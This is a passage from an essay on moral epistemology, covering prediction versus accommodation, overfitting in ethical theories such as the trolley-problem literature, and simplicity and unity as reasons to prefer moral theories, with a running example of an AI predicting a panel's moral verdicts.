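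Scerri and Worrall (2001), in *Prediction and the Periodic Table*, dispute most of this. Mendeleev shared the Davy Medal with the German chemist Lothar Meyer, whose table was essentially the same but who had predicted no new elements. The citation praises the regularities among known elements and does not mention the new ones. Scerri and Worrall also find little evidence that chemists were generally sceptical at first. Mendeleev's first paper, from 1869, appeared in German almost at once, which was unusual for Russian science. It already had question marks where the three elements would go.

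The popular story also leaves out Mendeleev's failures. He was confident that elements lighter than hydrogen existed. He thought one of them made up the ether, the medium then thought to carry light, and calculated its atomic weight as 0.17. One historian's list of his later predictions contains five successes and four failures. Even for gallium, he expected a melting point much higher than the actual figure of about 30°C. Anyone who judged his method only by the three famous successes would have overestimated it.

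Scerri and Worrall think that some of the results Mendeleev's table accommodated were at least as important as the ones it predicted. Their main example is argon, a gas that chemists discovered and then had to fit into the table. They add that the French chemist who found gallium knew nothing of Mendeleev's prediction, so he could just as well have found it in 1868, before Mendeleev published the table. Since Mendeleev did not need gallium to construct the table, they consider it "frankly bizarre" to suppose that the earlier discovery would have supported the table much less.

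The historian Stephen Brush found no sign in several other episodes that scientists gave extra weight to predictions, but he concluded in 1996 that chemists did so in Mendeleev's case. The record makes it hard to tell who is right, because chemists were judging the successful predictions and the impressive fit with known elements at the same time. William Crookes wrote in 1877 that chemists should await eka-silicon with "anxious interest" for what it would show about the theory. He saw the prediction as a test, but that doesn't tell us whether he would have given the element less weight if it had already been known. Even if chemists did give the predictions extra weight, they may have been wrong to do so.

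### Does fitting a result count for anything?

Some philosophers have held that a result gives no support to a theory built to fit it. Ronald Giere argued for this view in 1984 on the grounds that facts used to build a theory "had no chance of refuting" it.

Deborah Mayo answers Giere's argument with a simple case. A teacher adds up her students' test scores, divides by the number of students, and announces the average. She built her claim entirely from the scores, and her method would have produced a claim that fitted them whatever they were. The scores are still excellent evidence for the claim, because the average could be wrong only if she made a mistake in the arithmetic. Giere confuses a method that fits any data with a method that would fit the data even if its conclusion were false.

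So accommodation can give strong support, and predictivists today claim only that prediction gives more. John Maynard Keynes rejected even this claim in 1921. He argued that someone who proposes a theory before seeing the evidence usually has some other reason to believe it. When the evidence arrives, the theory has two kinds of support, and people wrongly attribute the extra support to the timing. If the theory was only a guess, Keynes wrote, the luck of coming first adds nothing to its value.

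### The coin predictor

Maher disagreed with Keynes about guesses. In his best-known example, one person watches 99 tosses of what seems to be a normal coin, records the results, and predicts that the hundredth toss will be heads. Another person, who appears to be guessing, writes down a hundred results before the first toss. Her first 99 results all turn out to be correct, and she also predicted heads for the hundredth.

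Both people gave the same list, and the same 99 tosses agree with it. But the people Maher asked gave the first person's last prediction a probability of about a half and the second person's a probability close to one. Anyone can copy down results, but the chance of guessing 99 of them correctly is less than one in 10²⁹. It is far more likely that the second person has some reliable way of predicting the coin, even if nobody can imagine what it is.

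This also answers the puzzle about the two notebooks. The logical relation between the list and the tosses is the same in both cases, but the total evidence differs because we also know that one person had seen the tosses and the other had not. That difference bears on whether the method that produced the list is reliable. If it is, whatever else it produces is more likely to be true.

Maher reads the history of chemistry in the same way. When John Newlands presented an earlier arrangement of the elements in 1866, someone asked him whether he had tried putting them in alphabetical order. Chemists thought looking for such patterns was no better than guessing, and on Maher's account Mendeleev's predictions persuaded them to take the search seriously.

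### Ten correct verdicts

The same calculation works for moral verdicts, where no method is likely to be perfect. Suppose that the AI's method of building moral theories has a probability of 0.1 of being reliable. A reliable method predicts each of the panel's yes-or-no verdicts with a probability of 0.95, and an unreliable one with a probability of 0.5. The AI builds a theory, predicts ten verdicts it has not seen, and gets all ten right. The likelihood ratio is

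(0.95 ÷ 0.5)¹⁰ = 1.9¹⁰ ≈ 613.

Before the test, the odds that the method was reliable were 1 to 9. Multiplying by 613 makes them about 68 to 1, a probability of about 0.99.

Now suppose the AI sees the ten verdicts first and builds a theory to fit them. If either kind of method could have done this, the fit has a probability of 1 on both hypotheses. The likelihood ratio is then 1, so the probability that the method is reliable stays at 0.1.

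| | AI predicts ten verdicts | AI fits ten verdicts afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of success if the method is reliable | 0.60 | 1 |
| Probability of success if it is unreliable | 0.001 | 1 |
| Likelihood ratio | 613 | 1 |
| Probability afterwards that the method is reliable | 0.99 | 0.1 |
| Probability of getting an eleventh verdict right | 0.94 | 0.55 |

A single mistake makes a large difference. If the AI gets nine of the ten right, the ratio falls to about 32 and the probability that its method is reliable is 0.78.

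The figure of 613 depends on the ten cases being independent. If they are ten versions of one story, and a method that gets one right will get them all right, the ratio is only 1.9 and the probability rises from 0.1 to 0.17. The figure also depends on an unreliable method doing no better than chance. That makes the test much too easy, because an AI could beat chance by repeating common opinion.

The starting probability also matters. If only one method in ten thousand were reliable, ten correct predictions would raise the probability that a method is reliable to about 6 per cent. Eric Barnes makes a similar objection to the coin example. He imagines a large community in which everyone tries to predict coin tosses, so that a member with a perfect record looks more like a lottery winner than a reliable predictor.

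Fitting the verdicts leaves the probability at 0.1 only if an unreliable method could have fitted them as easily as a reliable one. A method that only proposes theories with one or two principles might fail to fit ten verdicts, so success is some evidence in its favour. The calculation is also about the method rather than any particular theory, and verdicts the AI has already seen can still count against a rival theory that contradicts them.

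Marc Lange changed the coin example to show that prediction itself may not be what matters. Suppose that the 99 tosses alternate perfectly between heads and tails, and both people expect tails next. There is now little reason to trust the person who predicted the tosses more than the one who watched them, because anyone can see the pattern. In Maher's version, the tosses look random, and only the successful predictions suggest that something connects them. Worrall argues in *Prediction and accommodation revisited* that Maher has not found any scientifically significant way in which the order of theory and evidence matters, and that Maher's view is a less well-formulated version of Worrall's own.

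### Fudging, aiming and endorsing

Peter Lipton looked instead at what can go wrong when someone fits a theory to a result. Chemists once believed that burning substances gave off something called phlogiston. When they learned that some substances gain weight as they burn, defenders of the theory suggested that phlogiston had negative weight. This fitted the result but clashed with their other beliefs about substances. Lipton called this kind of adjustment fudging. A theorist may fudge her theory without noticing if she knows the result it has to match, but she can't fudge it to match a result she doesn't know. Other people therefore have some reason to trust a theory less when it was fitted to a result than when it predicted the result.

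Scerri and Worrall reply that experts don't need to rely on suspicion, since they can examine a theory and see whether it has been fudged. They can certainly do this with negative weight, but it's harder with a moral theory that has forty exceptions, each of which sounds reasonable by itself. If they can see that a theory has not been fudged, though, Lipton's explanation gives them no further reason to care when the evidence came in.

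Roger White compares a theorist to an archer. He argues that we need to explain why the theorist chose a theory that implies a certain result, but not why the theory implies it, which is a matter of logic. Perhaps she designed the theory to imply the result, or perhaps her way of choosing theories is well aimed at the truth. Her choice is no evidence of good aim if we know that she designed the theory to fit, but good aim becomes a more likely explanation if we know that she didn't.

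White thinks this advantage would remain even for someone who knew all the scientists' evidence. How well a theorist aims at the truth depends on factors such as the accuracy of her instruments and her standards for judging evidence, and nobody can fully check these by inspecting them. A record of successful predictions is further evidence that her instruments and standards work.

Barnes (2008), in *The Paradox of Predictivism*, also argues that successful predictions show something about the predictor, namely that she is credible. But he thinks what matters is why she *endorses* the theory, not how she built it. By endorsing, he means publicly giving the theory a high enough probability that her credibility is at stake. If she came across the theory while trying to explain a result, but then found enough other reasons to endorse it without relying on that result, Barnes would still count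 the result as predicted.

When a credible scientist endorses a theory in this way, her colleagues learn that she has background beliefs that support it. If the prediction succeeds, they have more reason to think those beliefs are true. Keynes similarly argued that people who make predictions usually have other reasons for their theories, but Barnes thinks successful predictions also confirm those reasons.

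### What does prediction add if we can inspect the theory?

Syrjänen (2022), in *The Epistemic Role of Prediction in Science*, reviews these arguments and finds no general or substantial advantage for prediction. He describes two researchers who have the same two data sets of 200 observations each. One fits a model to the first set and then predicts the second reasonably well. The other fits a model to all 400 observations. The models are about equally simple, and both researchers have used a standard check against overfitting. Syrjänen sees no compelling reason to prefer the first researcher's model, and thinks the second researcher's may be slightly better because it uses more data.

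He argues that much of the apparent benefit of predicting the second set comes just from having it. The AI experiment faces the same trade-off, since the AI can't learn from verdicts the researchers hold back. Syrjänen also argues that because scientists compete and try many theories over long periods, some theories will make impressive predictions whether or not they are true.

But unlike the coin predictor, his two researchers show everyone their models and methods. Douglas and Magnus think that real scientists usually fall somewhere between these two cases. They often work with incomplete theories, and they disagree about which theories are simple or explain things well. They can more easily agree on whether a prediction came true. Syrjänen replies that evaluators who can't see the model may be able to get the same assurance from a larger sample. I find this more convincing for measurements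 than for moral cases, where a thousand more verdicts about promises may reveal little about how a theory handles punishment.

Accommodation may have an advantage of its own. Dellsén (2025), in *An Epistemic Advantage of Accommodation over Prediction*, points out that someone who has announced a prediction has a motive to manipulate the data to match it. If the data came before the theory, nobody can have manipulated them to support it. Dellsén thinks prediction could still have other advantages, and which matters more will depend on the case. Locking away the AI's predictions until the panel has finished removes much of the worry about manipulation, because nobody can steer the panel towards answers they haven't seen.

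Dellsén's claim about accommodation has the same form as *weak predictivism*, the view that prediction matters only as a sign of something else in a theory's favour, such as a reliable method or the absence of fudging. *Strong predictivism* holds that prediction is better in itself. Few philosophers now defend the strong view, and White has called the weak one uncontroversial.

If weak predictivism is correct, the value of a prediction depends on what people can find out without it. Suppose the AI's theory consists of five short principles. Philosophers can read them and see whether any contains an exception added only to rescue one verdict, so a successful prediction will add little to their confidence that the theory is not fudged. The process by which the AI came up with the principles will probably be much harder to inspect, so ten correct predictions could still be substantial evidence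 about whether that process is reliable.

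## Do moral philosophers overfit their theories to cases?

A moral theory can fit the known verdicts too closely. Some verdicts are mistakes, because people misread a case or share a prejudice, and a theory with enough special clauses will reproduce those mistakes and then get new cases wrong. Statisticians call this *overfitting*, and several philosophers suspect it is common in ethics.

### Five ratings and a curve that fits them all

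Suppose a panel rates, on a scale from 0 to 10, how acceptable it is to harm one person to save others. The average ratings for saving one, two, three, four and five people are 2, 3, 5, 5 and 7. A researcher wants to predict the rating for saving six.

The straight line that comes closest to these ratings is

rating = 0.8 + 1.2 × (number saved).

The straight line gives 2.0, 3.2, 4.4, 5.6 and 6.8 for the five cases, slightly missing four of the panel's ratings, and it predicts 8 for six people. She could instead use a quartic, an equation with terms up to the fourth power. Its five adjustable numbers, or parameters, are enough to match any five ratings exactly, but this quartic predicts 22 for six people, on a scale that stops at 10. The panel gave the same rating for saving three people and four, perhaps by chance, and the quartic has to bend so sharply to reproduce this that it goes off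 the scale beyond five people.

In the 1970s the Japanese statistician Hirotugu Akaike devised a way to score models that takes account of this danger. The Akaike criterion is

AIC = 2*k* − 2 ln *L*,

where *k* is the number of parameters and *L* is the probability of the data according to the best-fitting version of the model. Lower scores are better. A closer fit lowers the score, but every extra parameter adds 2. The penalty is there because a model always looks better on the data that set its parameters than it will on new data. Akaike showed that in large samples ln *L* is too high by about *k* on average.

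To score the ratings, the researcher also needs to know how noisy they are. The table gives the scores for two sizes of typical random error, leaving out a constant that is the same for every model within a row. The flat line predicts the average rating regardless of how many people are saved.

| | Flat line | Straight line | Quartic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 1 | 2 | 5 |
| Sum of squared misses | 15.2 | 0.8 | 0 |
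| Score if the typical error is 1 point | 17.2 | 4.8 | 10 |
| Score if the typical error is 0.3 points | 170.9 | 12.9 | 10 |
| Prediction for six people | 4.4 | 8 | 22 |

The straight line scores much better on the criterion if the ratings are often wrong by a point, but the quartic scores better if they are accurate to within a few tenths, because the line's small misses are then hard to attribute to chance. Five points are far too few to trust the criterion, as the impossible 22 shows. With larger samples, though, it is still true that more accurate data can justify more complexity.

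Malcolm Forster and Elliott Sober argued in 1994 that overfitting helps explain why scientists prefer simple theories. A simple theory is less able to fit the errors in the data, so it tends to predict better. A scientist can accept this argument without believing that the world is simple.

Overfitting also bears on the dispute about prediction and accommodation. Suppose the researcher had held back the rating for saving five people. A cubic, which has four parameters, passes exactly through the other four ratings and predicts 0 for the missing one. A straight line fitted to the same four predicts 6.5, and the panel's rating was 7. Hitchcock and Sober, in *Prediction Versus Accommodation and the Risk of Overfitting* (2004), suggest that accommodation is a defective method only when the researcher does not guard against overfitting. A successful prediction is evidence that she did. If her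 colleagues already know this, perhaps because she used Akaike's criterion, they learn much less from the prediction. Both of Syrjänen's researchers had checked for overfitting, which is one reason he found no advantage for prediction.

Counting parameters can fail as a test for overfitting. Some very large neural networks fit noisy data exactly and still predict new data well, which statisticians call benign overfitting. *What is overfitting* (2021) points out that this is puzzling only to someone who expects simpler models to generalise better. So an AI with billions of parameters might still produce a moral theory that isn't overfitted. To find out, we would have to test the theory on new cases.

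### What one wrong verdict can do

Philosophers often propose a general principle, find a case in which it gives the wrong answer, and reject or amend the principle. They rarely fit equations to ratings. Williamson (2023), in *Overfitting and Degrees of Freedom*, compares them to scientists who permanently reject a theory as soon as one observation contradicts it. A single mistaken observation can then eliminate a true theory, so he calls such a method error-fragile, a term he takes from Joshua Alexander and Jonathan Weinberg.

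A large set of verdicts will almost inevitably contain mistakes. Suppose each of the three hundred verdicts in the AI experiment has a 99 per cent chance of being correct, and the errors are independent. The chance that at least one is wrong is still about 95 per cent, so a theory that fits all three hundred is almost certainly wrong about at least one case.

Williamson doubts that more careful thought would solve the problem. Philosophers have already considered the standard cases for decades, and their verdicts mostly match those of other people. But people may all rely on the same mental shortcut, which can work well in ordinary life and still mislead everyone in the same unusual case. He thinks philosophers should keep using thought experiments, just as scientists should keep using real ones, but should limit how easily their theories can adapt to whatever verdicts come in. A wrong verdict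 will then stand out as one the theory can't explain, and people will have a reason to re-examine it.

Scientists measure this adaptability in *degrees of freedom*, usually the number of independent parameters in a model. Williamson's main example of a philosophical project with too many degrees of freedom is the attempt to define knowledge. Philosophers once defined it as justified true belief. In 1963 Edmund Gettier described people whose justified beliefs are true only by luck, and who don't seem to have knowledge. Others added conditions to exclude Gettier's cases, critics found new counterexamples, and the definitions grew longer for decades without stabilizing. Williamson thinks Gettier was right about his cases, but that philosophers were wrong to keep adding conditions in the hope that a correct definition of this kind existed.

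He admits that counting parameters is only a rough guide even in science. A wave with three parameters can pass through almost any set of points if its peaks are close enough together, so a cubic equation is usually the more sensible choice even though it has four. Counting parameters is harder in ethics. A clause such as "unless the lie prevents serious harm" might contain one parameter, or several if "serious" and "harm" can each be stretched to suit the case.

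### How much to trust a counterexample

Hanson (2002), in *Why Health Is Not Special*, treats moral philosophy as a form of curve-fitting. Intuitions about cases are the data, sets of principles are the curves, and various errors make the intuitions deviate from the moral truth. The larger someone expects the errors to be, the simpler the principles she should prefer. Hanson, an economist, applies this to health care, where he thinks many intuitions are suspect because they evolved in circumstances that no longer exist and quietly favour one's own group. He adds that widespread distrust of intuitions might lead someone to a very simple theory such as utilitarianism, though it need not.

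Beckstead (2013), who credits Hanson with the comparison, works out what it implies for counterexamples. Suppose the rest of the evidence makes a theory 90 per cent likely, and people then give a verdict that contradicts it in a kind of case where they are right 60 per cent of the time. If the theory's only rival implies the verdict, the odds in the theory's favour fall from 9:1 to 6:1, a probability of about 86 per cent. Five such verdicts with independent errors would reduce it to 54 per cent. But if the five cases are variations on one story and the same feature misleads people each time, the probability stays at about 86 per cent.

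Beckstead uses two compasses to explain the difference between random and systematic error. If a compass needle wanders equally to both sides of north, a hiker can find north fairly accurately by averaging many readings. But if the needle is set too far east, more readings will only make her more confident of the wrong direction. He thinks moral errors are often systematic, and cites the long history of confident and widely shared opinions about slaves, women and foreigners.

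Beckstead takes some counterexamples seriously. One is aimed at average utilitarianism, which ranks outcomes by people's average well-being. The theory implies that a hell full of people in agony would improve if it also contained many others whose suffering was slightly less severe. He considers this a strong objection because supporters of the theory never intended that result, the case is unlike the ones they had in mind, and nearly everyone is sure that adding miserable lives makes things worse.

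When errors are biased, he advises relying more on other grounds for belief, such as background theories, simplicity and initial hunches about which theories are plausible. But hunches about general principles come from people with the same upbringing and interests as hunches about cases, so they may share their biases. Simplicity doesn't remove the bias either, because a simple theory fitted to judgments that all err in the same direction will err in that direction too.

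### Kant's exception for husbands

*Moral Overfitting*, by Powers, is the fullest treatment of the problem in ethics. It distinguishes moral laws from moral models. A moral law is an exceptionless principle that helps make acts right or wrong. A moral model predicts whether an act is right or wrong from a description of the case, but does not help make it so. Models can simplify or even be partly false, and two useful models can contradict each other. Physicists likewise use the Standard Model of particle physics even though it leaves out gravity.

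One of her examples is a utilitarian who believes that the right act is the one that actually has the best results. Since nobody can know all the results in advance, this utilitarian might use as a model the principle that the right act is the one with the best foreseeable results. The utilitarian thinks this principle is false as a law, but it will usually give her the right answer.

Powers illustrates overfitting with Kant's views on marriage. Kant's principle that people must treat everyone as an end, and never merely as a means, does not distinguish between men and women, and a marriage in which the husband rules the wife seems to violate it. Kant nevertheless defended such marriages by appealing to the husband's natural superiority. Most people around him saw nothing wrong with them, so a philosopher who wanted to match common opinion would have had to add something to the principle.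 Powers does not claim to know that Kant reasoned this way, but she thinks the resulting model has the typical faults of an overfitted one.

The added claim about husbands is ad hoc, and a theorist who allows herself such additions can fit her theory to any opinion. It also leads to further errors, because a model that includes male superiority implies that unequal pay and the exclusion of women from public life are acceptable. The addition hides the bad data too, since the conflict between the original principle and common opinion might have led someone to question the opinion.

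A test on held-out cases would probably not have exposed this error. If researchers had asked Kant's neighbours about a hundred arrangements between husbands and wives and held back half of the answers, the amended principle would have predicted that half better than the original principle. Such a test detects when a theory has been fitted to random mistakes, but not when it has been fitted to a prejudice shared by everyone surveyed. Powers can still call Kant's model overfitted because she judges models by whether they predict the moral facts, and the neighbours were wrong about those.

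### Did the trolley principles predict anything?

Powers thinks that contemporary philosophers run the same risk, above all in the literature on runaway trolleys. The index of one recent book by the American philosopher Frances Kamm lists twenty-five cases under "trolley problem", many with variations. Since philosophers published the main principles and cases over several decades, we can check which came first.

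In 1967 the philosopher Philippa Foot described the driver of a runaway tram who can either stay on course and kill five workmen or steer onto another track and kill one. Most people think he may steer, but they don't think a judge may frame an innocent man to prevent a riot that would kill five people. A traditional explanation is the doctrine of double effect, which goes back to the medieval philosopher Thomas Aquinas. It can permit causing a death as a side effect, but not as a means. The driver would be glad if the man on the other track escaped, whereas the judge needs the innocent man's death to prevent the riot.

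Foot pointed out a case that the doctrine seems to get wrong. A hospital can save five patients by making a gas, but this will release deadly fumes into the room of another patient, who cannot be moved. His death is only a side effect, yet making the gas seems wrong. Foot proposed instead that duties not to harm people are stricter than duties to help them. The driver will kill someone whichever way he goes, so he should kill as few as possible. The judge and the hospital would harm one person in order to help others.

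Foot's principle fitted all three cases, but she had devised it with them in view. Judith Jarvis Thomson provided new cases in papers published in 1976 and 1985, including two from Freivogel's example, Bridge and Bystander. In Bridge, someone can save five people by pushing a man off a bridge in front of a trolley. Foot's principle forbids this, and most people think it is wrong. In Bystander, a passer-by can throw a switch to divert the trolley onto a side track, where it will kill one person. Foot's principle forbids her to throw it, because if she does nothing she only fails to help the five, but most people think she may. Foot's principle was therefore right about only one of these two cases, while the doctrine of double effect, which is centuries older than either, was right about both.

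Thomson then altered the side track so that it curves back towards the five. In this Loop Case, a diverted trolley will still kill them unless it hits the man on the side track and stops. The bystander now needs the trolley to hit him, so double effect forbids her to turn it. Thomson thought a little extra track could not make such a moral difference, and concluded that the bystander may still turn the trolley. Beckstead reports that some philosophers reject double effect mainly because of this case.

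That is a lot to rest on one verdict, especially one that Thomson supported with an argument. Rawls's 1951 conditions would exclude any judgment a person reached by applying a principle.

In 1985, Thomson proposed that the bystander turns a threat to five people into a threat to one without infringing that person's rights, whereas pushing a man off a bridge infringes his. Her explanation agreed with her verdicts on Bystander, Bridge and the Loop Case, but she had already reached those verdicts when she gave it.

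Kamm later developed much more elaborate principles. According to *The Method of Moral Hypothesis* (Makin 2012), she is unusual in preferring to complicate a rule rather than give up a verdict that contradicts it. To deal with the Loop Case, she distinguished between doing something *in order to* produce an effect and doing it *because* the effect will occur. A bystander might turn the trolley because the man will stop it from coming back, but not in order to hit him. The distinction may be a good one, but she introduced it after Thomson had published the verdict it explains.

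Her later cases separate factors that the earlier ones combined. In the Tractor Case, a tractor is also heading for the five, and if someone turns the trolley, it will hit one person whose body will stop the tractor. In a second version, the turned trolley still kills the one person, but it stops the tractor by pressing a switch, so the death does nothing to help. These cases could test a principle stated beforehand. But when the same philosopher writes the cases, gives the verdicts and revises the principles, readers can't easily tell a prediction from a revision.

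Makin recounts that Thomson changed her mind about Bystander in 2008, accepting Foot's principle and concluding that the bystander may *not* turn the trolley. She suggested that people think otherwise because throwing a switch is so undramatic that they overlook the killing. She thus treated the common verdict on Bystander, the best-known counterexample to Foot's principle, as an error in the data. Makin asks why the distinction between harming and failing to help should justify our verdicts when the distinction between dramatic and undramatic killing only explains them away. Thomson said that she knew of no convincing account of why duties not to harm are stricter than duties to help.

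Most of the principles in this history came after the verdicts they explain. Beckstead suggests that someone torn between double effect and a more complicated view like Kamm's should move towards double effect once she realises how unreliable verdicts are. Double effect's success with Bystander and Bridge gives her some further reason to do so, though the gas case is still a reason to doubt it. Whether simplicity is a sign of truth in ethics is a separate question.

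### Which cases should a theory have to fit?

Powers considers several remedies that scientists use for overfitting and finds most of them unhelpful in ethics. Choosing the simpler model works only as a tiebreaker, because a more complex one may explain more. Checking whether models agree doesn't help either, because they agree about the easy cases and philosophers want help with the hard ones. She also questions holding back some cases to test the finished model, because it isn't clear how to choose them and there may not be enough good cases to spare.

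The researchers in the AI experiment can answer the first doubt by choosing at random. They can reduce the second by using cross-validation, in which they leave out each case in turn, build the theory from the rest and check whether it predicts the missing one, so that every rating is used for both building and testing. When this is done with the five ratings for harming one person to save others, the straight line is never off by more than 0.9 points. The cubic through the remaining four ratings is off by at least 1.2 points every time and by 7 points twice. A philosopher can't cross-validate her own theory this way because she can't forget a verdict she already knows, but a computer program can start again without it. An AI could also write many more cases, although people would still have to judge them.

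Powers proposes revising a model only in response to cases that a simple rule can generate and that all call for the same kind of evaluation. When she asks students to invent their own Gettier cases, they nearly always manage it in five minutes, which suggests that these cases have a common recipe. Trolley cases such as Bystander and Bridge also come from a simple recipe, in which someone can harm one person to save many. She thinks the Tractor Cases may need extra ingredients, so if a model gives an odd result for them, perhaps it should not have been tested on them.

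This would prevent much pointless revision, but the boundary is hard to draw. The person in the Tractor Case can also harm one to save many, so the recipe seems to fit that case as well as it fits Bridge. If an extra tractor is enough to exclude a case, an extra stretch of track might exclude the Loop Case, and a theorist could find an extra ingredient in almost any case that conflicted with her theory. Powers admits that she has no general test for when a recipe is too complex, and that some strange cases may turn out to matter a great deal. A theorist who declared in advance which cases her model covers at least could not move the boundary later.

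The proposal is also meant only for models. A moral law has no exceptions, so it must give the right answer in the Tractor Case too, and Powers accepts that anyone looking for the law has to consider such cases. According to the philosopher Gideon Rosen, if a principle has a counterexample, the philosopher has not yet found what makes the act wrong and must start again. But the law has to match the *correct* verdict on the Tractor Case, and people may be especially bad at judging situations so unlike any they have met. Someone looking for an exceptionless law can therefore consider strange cases while giving less weight to people's judgments about them.

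### Should cases confirm principles at all?

Makin thinks the whole practice is misguided. He compares a moral theory to a general theory of jokes. If principles that matched our sense of humour very well implied that one of our favourite jokes was not funny, we would reject the principles and still find the joke funny. People can be wrong about what is funny, he says, but nobody finds this out from a formula that summarises their other reactions.

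The comparison rests on a distinction between evidence and reasons. Paw prints and an overturned bin are evidence that a raccoon is in the house, but they aren't the reason it is there. In ethics, according to Makin, we ask for reasons. For example, it would be wrong to tell Jones a certain story because it would hurt her feelings, and anyone who understands this sees why telling it is wrong. Knowing that a principle fits three hundred other verdicts doesn't give us that understanding.

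Makin imagines a Rule of Open Doors, which tells people to do whatever will open the most doors. Even if the rule happened to match nine-tenths of our moral judgments, nobody would give up the remaining tenth to fit the rule. He concedes that the example may be unfair, because it is hard to believe that such a rule could match so many judgments.

The AI's theory has about the same success rate, with ninety-one correct predictions out of a hundred. If the Rule of Open Doors had predicted ninety-one new verdicts, the most likely explanation would be that opening doors is correlated with something that does matter, perhaps people's freedom to go where they like. That would be a good reason to investigate the rule and to expect it to do well on similar cases, but not to think that doors matter in themselves or to overrule a firm verdict.

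Makin extends his argument to principles that seem plausible in their own right. People discover what they believe partly by noticing how they judge cases, so a firm verdict against a principle is evidence that they never fully believed it. Oddly, Kant's approval of unequal marriage would then be evidence that he never really believed his principle about treating everyone as an end, which makes it harder to say that he was wrong by his own standards. A critic could still give him reasons against unequal marriage, such as what obedience does to a wife's life, but could not object merely because his verdict clashed with a principle that worked well elsewhere.

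Rules such as "be honest" do better on Makin's account, because a surprising verdict shows more about what a person counts as honest rather than refuting the rule. By Williamson's standard this is a weakness, since a rule that can fit any verdict predicts almost nothing about the next one.

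## Can simplicity and explanatory power choose between moral theories?

No held-out case can distinguish the AI's theory from its consequentialized copy, so anyone who prefers the original needs a reason other than its fit with verdicts. When two scientific theories fit the data equally well, scientists often choose the simpler one or the one that explains more. Philosophers call such features *theoretical virtues* and disagree about whether they are reasons to believe a theory or only reasons to use it.

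### One principle or seven duties

A simple moral theory has few basic principles and concepts. Hedonistic utilitarianism is about as simple as a moral theory can be. It holds that only pleasure and pain matter in themselves, and its one principle is that people should bring about the greatest balance of pleasure over pain.

The British philosopher W. D. Ross defended a longer theory in 1930. He listed duties to keep promises, make up for past wrongs, return kindness, distribute benefits justly, help others, improve oneself and avoid harming people. He called these prima facie duties, meaning that a person should fulfil each one unless it conflicts with a weightier one. On this view Ruth has a duty to repay her loan and a duty to help the people who use the food bank. She has to judge which is weightier, and Ross offers no formula for doing so.

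Ross did not think brevity made a moral theory better. Zhao's *Can Moral Anti-Realists Theorize?* quotes his remark that "loyalty to the facts" is worth more than "a hastily reached simplicity". The facts he meant were that several different things matter morally. He thought any mature person could see this without proof, just as she can see that a mathematical axiom is true. If he was right, a theory that gives promises no weight of their own is false, however elegant it is.

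It isn't always obvious which theory is simpler. *The Big Picture in Normative Ethics* points out that a theory can have a short list of duties and a long manual for weighing them. Changing a theory to match a rival's verdicts usually makes it less simple. A consequentialized theory has to include in its outcomes everything its rival treats as relevant, so it can't keep the utilitarian's short list of pleasure and pain. A deontologized theory loses the brevity of something like the Ten Commandments. Baumann thinks philosophers can only compare such theories case by case. Parfit's three theories are about equally simple, since they share all their principles and each adds one claim about why those principles are correct.

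### Is simplicity a sign of truth?

One defence of simplicity, which underlies the Akaike criterion, is that simple theories tend to predict better when the data are noisy. This doesn't help us choose between deontically equivalent theories, because they are right and wrong about the same cases. Neither can predict better, even if one has a single principle and the other has forty. If a researcher adjusted both theories to fit some new verdicts, the longer one might start to fit errors in those verdicts. But the adjusted theories would then no longer agree, and a new case could test them against each other.

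A different defence is that the moral truth is likely to be simple. Zhao observes that moral realists disagree about this. Naturalists, who think moral facts are part of the natural world, tend to expect simple explanations because scientists have often found them there. Non-naturalists think moral facts are of a separate kind, so they lack that reason, and many reject general moral theories.

Past success might also be a reason to trust simplicity. Kepler's elliptical orbits did away with epicycles, the circles upon circles of earlier astronomy, and later evidence supported him. Baumann, in *Skeptical Repercussions*, finds nothing like this in ethics. Consequentialists have long promoted their theory as simple, but their opponents haven't been persuaded, and some reply that a more complicated theory is truer to moral experience. Baumann takes this as a sign that simplicity may not indicate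 truth in ethics, but it is a weak sign, because people can resist a good argument for centuries. A bigger difference between astronomy and ethics is that astronomers could check Kepler's model against later observations, whereas no later verdict can show that the simpler of two equivalent moral theories is the true one.

### Unity and the identical essays

A theory is unified if it explains many verdicts with one principle instead of many. Zhao argues that unified theories are more likely to be true, adapting an argument from the philosopher of science Elliott Sober. Suppose two students hand in identical essays. This would be a remarkable coincidence if they had worked separately, but not if they had worked together. Their teacher should conclude that they worked together, unless she already had strong reason to rule that out.

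In the same way, it may be no coincidence that injuring people, breaking promises and failing to return kindness are all wrong. There might be a separate duty for each, or they might all be wrong because they cause suffering. Zhao argues that separate duties could have come in many combinations, while a single principle allows far fewer.

Suppose there are ten kinds of act, and people judge them all wrong. If each could be wrong or permissible independently of the others, there are 2¹⁰, or 1,024, possible lists of duties. Suppose also that only twenty features could plausibly be the one thing that makes acts wrong. Someone who thinks "one principle" and "many duties" equally likely, and spreads her confidence evenly within each, gives each principle a probability of 1/40 and each list a probability of 1/2,048. A principle that condemns all ten acts is then about 51 times as probable as the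 list that condemns all ten.

The principle may also conflict with some of the judgments. If people are right about each kind of act 90 per cent of the time, and their errors are independent, every conflict divides the odds in the principle's favour by 9. The table also gives the odds for other levels of reliability.

| How often people are right | No conflicts | One conflict | Two conflicts | Three conflicts |
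|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99 per cent | 51 | 0.5 | 0.005 | 0.00005 |
| 90 per cent | 51 | 5.7 | 0.6 | 0.07 |
| 75 per cent | 51 | 17 | 5.7 | 1.9 |

These invented numbers support Zhao's explanation of why realists disagree about bold new theories. Ross thought our judgments about basic duties were close to certain, so for him one conflict with them could be enough to reject a unified theory. The philosopher Michael Huemer shares some of Ross's views about moral intuition but thinks bias and misleading wording often distort it, so he can accept a theory that contradicts many more judgments.

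The figure of 51 depends on spreading confidence evenly over the 1,024 lists, and Ross need not do that. He would hardly have said that promise-breaking was as likely to be permissible as wrong before he looked into the matter. If each of the ten acts has a 90 per cent chance of being wrong on the view that there are many duties, the list on which all ten are wrong gets 35 per cent of the confidence in that view, which makes it seven times as probable as the principle. A utilitarian could object that the 90 per cent already includes what we know about promises, so using this knowledge again as evidence counts it twice. But it is hard to say how likely promise-breaking is to be wrong for someone who has set aside everything she knows about it. The argument does favour unity, but nobody knows how to measure by how much.

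Unity is easier to defend as a reason for using a theory. The philosopher Derek Baker argues that people discuss right and wrong largely to cooperate, and that they need general principles to do so because listing every act they intend to avoid wouldn't work. If someone explains that she objects to a lie because it treats people as mere tools, her listeners also have less reason to suspect that she objects only when a lie hurts her.

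### Distinctions that nothing further explains

A deep explanation appeals to something well removed from the case it explains. "Do not push people off bridges" gives the right verdict on Bridge, but it explains very little.

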